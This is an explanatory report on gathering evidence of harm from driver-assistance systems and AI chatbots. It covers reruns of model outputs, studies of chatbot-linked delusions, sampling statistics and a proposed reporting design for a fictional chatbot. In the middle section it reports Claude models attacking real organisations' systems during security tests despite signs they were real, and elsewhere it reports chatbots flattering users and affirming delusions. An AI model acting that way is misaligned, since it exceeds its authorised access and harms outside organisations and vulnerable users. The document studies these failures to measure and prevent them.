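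By late 2026 the agency's most active Tesla inquiries concerned Full Self-Driving, which also needs supervision but does more of the driving. One inquiry covers nine crashes, including a fatal one, in glare, dust or other conditions that impair the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports Tesla's estimate that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Gaps in how Tesla labelled its data may have hidden other crashes. The agency moved the inquiry to a more detailed stage in March and was still collecting answers in August, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

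The other inquiry concerns cars that ran red lights or crossed into oncoming lanes. Electrek (2026) reports that the inquiry had grown to cover 80 violations by December 2025, 62 of them reported in drivers' complaints. The standing order covers crashes, so a car that runs a red light without hitting anything usually enters the record only if somebody complains. Even mandatory reports can be late. NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of delayed crash reports from Tesla, which blamed a fault in its data collection and said the fault had been fixed.

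Waymo's driverless taxis are a clearer example of a change that did not end the problem. In November 2025 the company finished a software update meant to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the update because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. More driving and closer attention may explain some of those incidents, but the update did not stop the behaviour.

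A log can change the account of a single injury, as it did after a crash in Katy, Texas. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Early accounts said that a driver-assistance system had been in use, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). A month later, investigators said that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). That finding suggests that the software did not cause this crash, but it is not evidence about whether the software causes others.

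### Running the model again

An AI model can be given the same input thousands of times, unlike a driver in a car crash. If a chat log contains a dangerous answer, an engineer can give the model the conversation up to that point and have it generate the next reply 1,000 times. If 60 replies are dangerous, the rate is 6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.7% to 7.7%. If a newer version gives five dangerous replies in 1,000, the difference is far too large to be chance.

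Even if none of 1,000 replies is dangerous, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 in every million such conversations. The test also has to match the original conditions, including the model version, the system prompt and anything the chatbot had stored about the user. A company can usually reconstruct these if it has kept the records, but an outsider often can't and may end up testing a different model with the same name.

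In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions related to suicide 100 times each, which produced 9,000 answers. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between the lower levels of risk. Single questions are easier to repeat than the conversations behind many of the reported breakdowns, which developed over weeks as each answer influenced what the user wrote next.

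### A faulty setup or a shared tendency

Anthropic used reruns in 2026 to choose between two explanations for why its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One outside partner had built all the tests, so a faulty setup was an obvious possible cause of all the incidents. The other possibility was that the models shared a tendency to pursue a task despite signs that they were doing real harm.

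In July Anthropic reported three incidents that it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It considered them closer to operational failures because the models had repeatedly written that their surroundings were simulated. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised that judgment, admitting that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. The four incidents involved seven runs, but four of those runs repeated one test against the same target, so they should not count as independent evidence. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe, but that total is a poor denominator for an incident rate because most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to do this kind of harm.

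The researchers then restarted the three original incidents from chosen points, sometimes after editing the evidence the model could see:

- Claude Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the systems were real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real but assumed that the test allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.
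- An internal research model had stopped by itself once it realised that the systems were real. In most of the reruns it carried on.

The third result could not have come from reading the transcript, in which the model seemed to correct its own mistake. The reruns suggest that the good outcome was partly luck.

Anthropic also built a simulated copy of one incident and compared how different model versions behaved in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

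Both explanations were partly right. Anthropic believes the four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated, which would make the setup a necessary cause. But different models behaved differently under the same conditions, so the setup can't be the whole cause. Anthropic's staff found no single root cause in the models' training, though adding more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning they had seen. Changing the models might also help prevent incidents when some other setup fails. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

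### Why a rerun cannot explain an injury

The reruns at Anthropic could identify causes because the question was about what the models did. When a person is hurt, a rerun can show that a model often gives a certain answer, but not how the person would have responded to a better one. They might have calmed down, ignored it, or become ill anyway.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. Three months later he was in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. Bromide was fairly clearly the cause, because his blood contained a great deal of it, it is known to produce such symptoms, and he recovered with treatment. The chatbot's role was less clear because his doctors had no record of the conversation.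 When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. This makes his account plausible, but it does not show what answer he received or whether it included a warning.

### Chatbots, delusions and suicide

With delusions and suicide there is no substance to measure in the blood, so researchers have to rely on several weaker kinds of evidence. The most detailed are case reports. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Joseph Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged this belief. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medicine and relapsed three months later. Doctors often treat a relapse on renewed exposure as good evidence of a cause, but by then she had also stopped the medicine and resumed taking prescription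 stimulants. She had also slept badly before the first episode. Any of these could have contributed. The case supports general causation only by showing that the sequence can occur, and it doesn't settle whether the chatbot caused her psychosis, which is the question of specific causation.

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark. They found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. This search is less selective than press coverage, but it finds only cases in which the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. It also can't show how many of the 38 would have been just as ill without the chatbot.

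Samples of conversations give a closer view of what chatbots do. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Jared Moore and colleagues analysed more than 390,000 messages from the chats of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot presented itself as sentient in about 21% of its messages. These percentages do not describe ordinary use because all 19 people had reported harm, and the study did not compare them with heavy users who stayed well. Companies can draw random samples, but even in those, a worrying conversation may be a symptom of an illness that began before it. A complete log of one person's conversations can at least establish the order of events. If delusions appear in the first message, the chatbot did not start them, though it may have made them worse.

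Surveys cover far more people and include those who were not harmed. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed about 20,800 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026) and found that daily AI users had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. A survey taken at one time can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would be far below the doubling that courts look for, so it would not show that AI had probably caused any particular person's depression. Delusions and suicides are also too rare for a survey of this size to provide much evidence about them.

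Controlled studies assign people at random because those who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't. The month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned only whether people used text or voice and what they talked about. Participants still decided how long to chat, and nobody was assigned to go without a chatbot, so the study's finding about heavy users is only an association.

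*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested the effects of sycophancy in two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more. This is the most direct evidence that sycophantic answers change what people believe, and it supports one step in the mechanism that the lawsuits allege. But overconfidence about a quarrel is far less severe than psychosis, which no experiment could ethically try to produce.

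Chatbots can also help people. In a trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025), 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder either used a chatbot called Therabot or went on a waiting list. Depressive symptoms fell by about half among those with depression who used it. Therabot was built for therapy and staff monitored its messages, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots. But it is evidence against the claim that talking to a chatbot is harmful in itself, and it suggests investigators should ask which designs and versions do harm.

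The evidence makes it plausible that some chatbots worsen delusions or suicidal thinking in some people, but it does not establish how much they raise the risk. Without a relative risk, a court can't use the formula that worked for DES. It has to judge each plaintiff's case from the chat logs, the medical history and the testimony of people who knew the plaintiff. Experts may reasonably disagree about what would have happened without the chatbot.

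A case-control study of people with a first episode of psychosis could narrow that disagreement. It would need company logs as well as interviews, because heavy use just before a crisis may be an early symptom. Mania, for example, can keep someone awake and typing all night. Model changes offer another test. If a sycophantic version raises the risk, crises should become more common among its users after its release and less common after its withdrawal, while the rate among similar people who used something else stays about the same. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o lasted about five days, which is probably too short to show such a difference, but other versions stayed in use for months.

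## Reporting and sampling for deployed AI systems

To study what causes harm, investigators need reports they can tie to a particular model version. They also need a record of how people use the system when nothing goes wrong. Researchers have proposed several ways to collect the reports, but the record of ordinary use has to come from randomly sampled conversations.

### Three proposals for collecting reports

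Aggregated individual reporting (AIR) starts with the choice of an evaluated system, the one product or model that all the reports concern. That choice determines the affected population, the people who can report. For ChatGPT, this could include users' relatives, who may notice a delusion when the user does not. An organisation, called the administrator, collects the reports and decides how to combine them.

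The mechanism then works in three stages: reporting, aggregation and action. Dai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of administrator:

| Administrator | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's operator | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Has the logs and can change the system | Can ignore or hide the results |
| A customer | A hospital that uses AI to write up appointments | Can change how its staff use the product and press the supplier | Cannot repair the product |
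| An outside body | A regulator or charity | Can apply legal or public pressure | Knows little beyond the reports |

Many complaint systems handle complaints one at a time and don't look for patterns across them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, forwards each complaint about a bank to the bank, which must reply. Academics have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that had followed. By contrast, the staff who run VAERS, the vaccine reporting system, look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several that way.

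Longpre and colleagues (2025) focus on disclosing individual flaws. According to Dai and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues' paper reviews the law and existing disclosure methods, and offers a worksheet and a sample workflow for reporting a flaw. One good report may be enough if a particular prompt always makes a model reveal private data, but it is not enough to show whether a chatbot encourages delusions more often than its predecessor did. Dai and colleagues would use much of the same process to collect reports, then add the other two stages.

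Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a government reporting system modelled on those for medicines and aviation in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025). AI developers would have to report a short list of severe events, and anyone could report lesser harms voluntarily. They argue that broader reporting requirements would swamp an agency with poor reports and encourage companies to comply superficially. But most early complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o update would not have described events on a list of severe harms, so they could have reached the agency only as voluntary reports.

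Gailmard and colleagues also propose sending reports to existing agencies where possible, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot that gives medical, legal and emotional advice fits no single agency, so a central office would have to sort the reports. They acknowledge that any such reporting system would also need usage figures.

### Why reports need a second source

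People don't report failures they don't notice. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that people shared in return for free access. A language model labelled 63% of the conversations as failures of some kind. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those failures, and the failure was plainly visible in only 12%.

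The 79% figure partly reflects how people use chatbots. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so could not complain about the answer. Among longer conversations, half of the failures were invisible. The definition of failure was also broad, covering both false answers and plausible answers to the wrong question. Two AI models agreed on 94% of the labels, but they could have made the same mistakes. Even so, a company that waits for complaints will probably miss most failures of this kind.

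Users may like an answer that could harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up clicks than average, so a reporting button would do little to find them.

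Reports are still better than a sample at finding very rare failures, because anyone who uses the system can send one. If a chatbot has 60 million conversations a month and one in 10 million goes disastrously wrong, that is about six a month. A random sample of 100,000 of those conversations has only about a 1% chance of including any of the six. Reports can also describe what happened after the conversation ended, such as a hospital stay, which the company's logs usually can't.

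### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool of the same name that Anthropic built to study large numbers of conversations without having staff read them. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any description that still contains private information.

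Clio, a tool that sorts conversations by topic, put 94% of 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics in the right category. The researchers then ran it on a million real conversations. Clio doesn't need a list of harms in advance, so it can find unexpected uses. It led Anthropic to a network of automated accounts producing spam. But a tool that sorts topics well may still be poor at recognising rare failures, because that requires judging whether each answer was acceptable.

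Sharma and colleagues used Clio's methods to estimate how often such failures occur. They drew 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest on a four-level scale. It rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.

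Random error is small because the sample is so large, with a 95% interval of about 0.072% to 0.080%. Mistakes by the models matter much more. The first model wrongly removed slightly over 10% of the conversations with any moderate or severe problem. The second came within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a rating of "severe" counts as a match by this measure even if the human chose "moderate".

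The ratings mostly measure what might happen to a user. Only 0.048% of conversations showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and Sharma and colleagues consider this probably a minimum because few people return to the chat to describe the consequences. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could have missed a delusion that grew over several weeks of short chats.

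OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's estimates for its own users:

| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The percentages in these rows can't be added together, because some people show more than one sign and would be counted more than once. In the suicide row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* sets the estimates beside the company's figure of 800 million weekly users, 0.15% of which is about 1.2 million people. The number over a year could be similar if the same people show these signs every week, or many times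 larger if different people do.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. It says that a system sensitive enough to find most of these rare conversations will also flag harmless ones, but it gives no sample size, margin of error or false-alarm rate. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the true figure might be 0.03% or 0.2% rather than the reported 0.07%.

In the same post, OpenAI reports that an update cut undesired answers about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. That figure depends on judgments about which answers are acceptable, and clinicians who rated answers to sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

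### How many conversations a sample needs

If a failure occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none is

**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a random sample of about 30,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. If reviewers check 30,000 random conversations and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

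Measuring the rate takes far more conversations than finding one example:

| True rate | Sample for a 95% chance of at least one | Sample to estimate the rate to within about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 96 million |

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) includes a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 runs of a model. Even with that many runs, the exact 95% interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000.

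Comparing two versions takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update halved a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 470,000 conversations from each version. Small changes are hard to detect even in common events. In an online experiment described in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), one type of content made up an estimated 3.83% of what one group saw and 3.67% of what the other saw. The 95% intervals overlapped, so the sample did not show a clear difference. A cheaper automated measure, repeated every day, did detect the difference.

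These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every failure. No team can read a million conversations, so reviewers use a classifier, a program that sorts conversations, to find likely failures. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are dangerous, and that the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 90 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the flagged conversations would be dangerous. A company that published the raw count of flags would report about 11 times the true number of dangerous conversations.

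*AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian attitudes, uses a standard correction:

**true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

Here that gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or 1 in 10,000, the true rate. But if the company believed the false-alarm rate was 0.08% instead of 0.1%, its estimate would be more than three times the true rate. For rare failures, it is safer to have people check the 1,090 flagged conversations, count the 90 real failures and divide by the detection rate. The company can estimate the detection rate by planting known failures among the conversations, though real ones may be harder to spot.

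### A design for a fictional chatbot

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot called Marlow, which has 5 million weekly users and 60 million conversations a month. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists what the designer of a reporting system must specify: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the results. In Marlow's reporting system, any user, relative or doctor can report any harm they connect with the chatbot. The company runs the form and holds the logs, but a university team receives a copy of every report, draws random samples and publishes the results each month.

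The form records the time, the model version and the system prompt automatically. A missing version could mislead investigators, as General Motors did when it changed a part but kept the same part number. Hours of use come from account records, because some plaintiffs in the social media litigation gave impossible figures. People describe what happened in their own words before they choose a category, so that similar reports are not split across categories as they were at the car safety agency. They also say what happened after the conversation, and whether a lawyer or news story prompted them to report.

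Suppose 1,230 reports arrive in March. Staff find that 130 describe an event somebody else has already reported, and link each one to the earlier report. That leaves 1,100 incidents. Reports with nearly identical wording stay separate if they concern different people, because a law firm's clients may all have been hurt. Staff label these reports and run each analysis with and without them. The eight matching case summaries in the first ChatGPT petition, all written by one legal team, would have needed this label.

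The company gives each new version to a random 20% of users for its first four weeks. Because the choice is random, these users should be about as willing to report as everyone else. The university team sorts the incidents into four categories and applies the strict sequential test that Dai and colleagues adapted for reports. The team sets the test to detect a version with more than 1.5 times its expected share of incidents, and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The test raises an alarm if the new version accounts for 52 of the first 100 incidents in a category, where 20 would be expected. OpenAI's small trial in April 2025 measured users' approval, which the plaintiffs in the lawsuits now treat as part of the danger.

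An alarm leads to an investigation, because press coverage of the new version could have raised the number of reports. The team turns to its random sample of 100,000 conversations from the month and looks for those in which Marlow encouraged delusional or suicidal thinking:

| Version | Conversations sampled | Failures found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 20,000 | 12 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Old | 80,000 | 8 | 1 in 10,000 |

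If the versions were equally safe, the new one would do this much worse by chance about once in 10,000 tries. The juries in the early breast implant cases had no comparison like this. The company has agreed in advance to withdraw a version that fails in this way, but the old version isn't safe either. It would still produce about 6,000 such conversations a month if everyone used it. There is good reason to measure both versions, because the model OpenAI restored in 2025 was also sycophantic.

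The team also selects 2,000 users at random and uses software to examine their conversations for the whole month. Several of the ChatGPT lawsuits describe harm that developed over months, which a sample of single conversations could miss.

Fifty of the 1,100 incidents involve a death, a hospital stay or an immediate threat to life. A person reads each of these within a day, and the company preserves the full log and a working copy of the model version so that engineers can rerun the conversation, which nobody could do in the bromide poisoning case. Severe cases are handled separately because a small random sample could miss them, as it could have missed every suicide claim in the social media litigation, and because they are too unusual to include in an average.

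Reviewers can't study the other 1,050 incidents equally closely, so they draw some at random from each category. They then check whether Marlow did what the report describes and whether that broke the company's written rules:

| Category | Incidents | Drawn | Confirmed | Estimated total confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 200 | 40 | 24 | 120 |
| Medical advice | 150 | 30 | 18 | 90 |
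| Money and law | 100 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| Everything else | 600 | 30 | 3 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,050** | **120** | **51** | **300** |

Reviewers confirmed 51 of the 120 incidents they studied, or 43%. Because they deliberately sampled more heavily from the serious categories, the estimate for all 1,050 incidents was weighted to correct for this, giving 300, or 29%. The lawyers' picks in the social media litigation included too many large school districts, but could not be weighted in the same way.

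Both samples are needed to estimate the share of failures that lead to a confirmed report. The random sample found 20 failures in 100,000 conversations, which implies about 12,000 in the month. Reviewers estimated that about 120 mental health reports were correct, so roughly 1% of these failures led to a confirmed report. If that share rose to 3% after a television programme while the rate in the random sample stayed the same, the extra reports would be stimulated reporting.

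Each month the team publishes its results with a statement of their limits:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | New kinds of failure, and sudden changes | How common a failure is |
| Random conversations | How often Marlow gives a certain kind of answer | What happened to the user afterwards |
| Random sample of reports | What share of reports are correct | What share of users suffered harm |
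| Severe cases | That a failure is possible, and how it unfolded | How often it happens, or the typical harm |

The statement is meant to prevent errors such as using one school district's settlement to value all the other districts' claims. It also says that none of the four sources can prove what caused a particular person's injury.

### Objections

Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend. Clio shows that a company can study patterns without having staff read ordinary conversations. In a test on 5,000 conversations, its safeguards reduced private information in the final summaries to undetectable levels, but Tamkin and colleagues say they cannot offer a formal mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tests the safeguards by examining how an attacker might extract private information from the summaries. A minimum cluster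 size protects people only if the other conversations in the cluster are genuine, and an attacker with many fake accounts might be able to fill a cluster with fake conversations.

Stronger privacy also makes rare failures harder to find. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. With that minimum, Clio would discard a cluster of Marlow's 20 failures. A classifier could still count them, but somebody has to read flagged conversations to check the classifier. The company could ask a random group of users in advance for permission to read their conversations, though those who agree may have less to hide. Nobody has found a way to check rare, intimate conversations thoroughly without reading some of them.

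False and coordinated reports are a smaller problem when the administrator has logs. Reviewers can compare a report with the conversation, and a campaign that doubles the number of reports does not change the rate of harm in a random sample of conversations. Someone could also fake thousands of conversations, but that takes more work and leaves traces in account records. Reports about deleted conversations are harder to judge. Real victims who organise online can also look just like a coordinated campaign, as the sub-postmasters might have if they had all written to the Post Office in the same week. Dai and colleagues also worry that too few people will report, which can be tested only once a system is running.

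Companies' control of the logs is a more serious weakness. An operator could leave out embarrassing conversations, define failure narrowly or refuse to publish. In the Marlow design, an outside team chooses which conversations to draw and can hold a few test conversations to check that they appear in the logs. This would catch careless omissions, but a determined company could still recognise the test accounts. The published studies are also incomplete. Both of Anthropic's covered only consumer use, which leaves out businesses that build products on Claude.

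Outsiders can collect some data without the company's help. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers installed a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. According to Dai and colleagues, the reports showed that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of those videos and that people who did not speak English fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its system. Volunteers are also not a random sample, so projects like this can put pressure on a company but can't replace access to its logs.

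Companies may also fear that an honest report will be used as evidence against them. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would protect a company from punishment if it reported promptly and had not been wilfully negligent. American pilots who report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System get some immunity from enforcement, and Gailmard and colleagues credit the system's anonymity with improving safety culture. But pilots usually report their own mistakes, while an AI company would be reporting a product that may have injured thousands of people.

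A reasonable compromise would stop courts from treating a report as an admission of fault, but leave the logs and internal test results open to claimants. The sub-postmasters needed Fujitsu's Known Error Log to prove that Horizon was unreliable, and a rule that kept all fault records secret would have protected the Post Office. Nobody knows whether this limited protection would make AI companies candid. Users also have reason to fear reporting, because a person who reports a breakdown hands over intimate conversations that the company's lawyers might later use in court. A safe harbour for companies would not protect users from that.

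Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. Rating each conversation for harm with a stronger model would cost more, and human review would cost more than either. The classifier described earlier would flag roughly 120 conversations in Marlow's monthly sample for people to read. If each took ten minutes and each of the 120 sampled reports took an hour, the work would take about 140 hours a month. Severe cases would add to that, but a company with 5 million weekly users can afford the staff time.

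Smaller developers may not be able to pay for a reporting system, and outside administrators rarely have steady funding. Dai and colleagues note that foundations fund many independent audits and that several auditing projects have disappeared, including UberCheats, a browser extension for Uber drivers. A levy on large AI companies could fund an independent administrator, but a legislature would have to impose it, and the administrator would need protection from the companies funding it.
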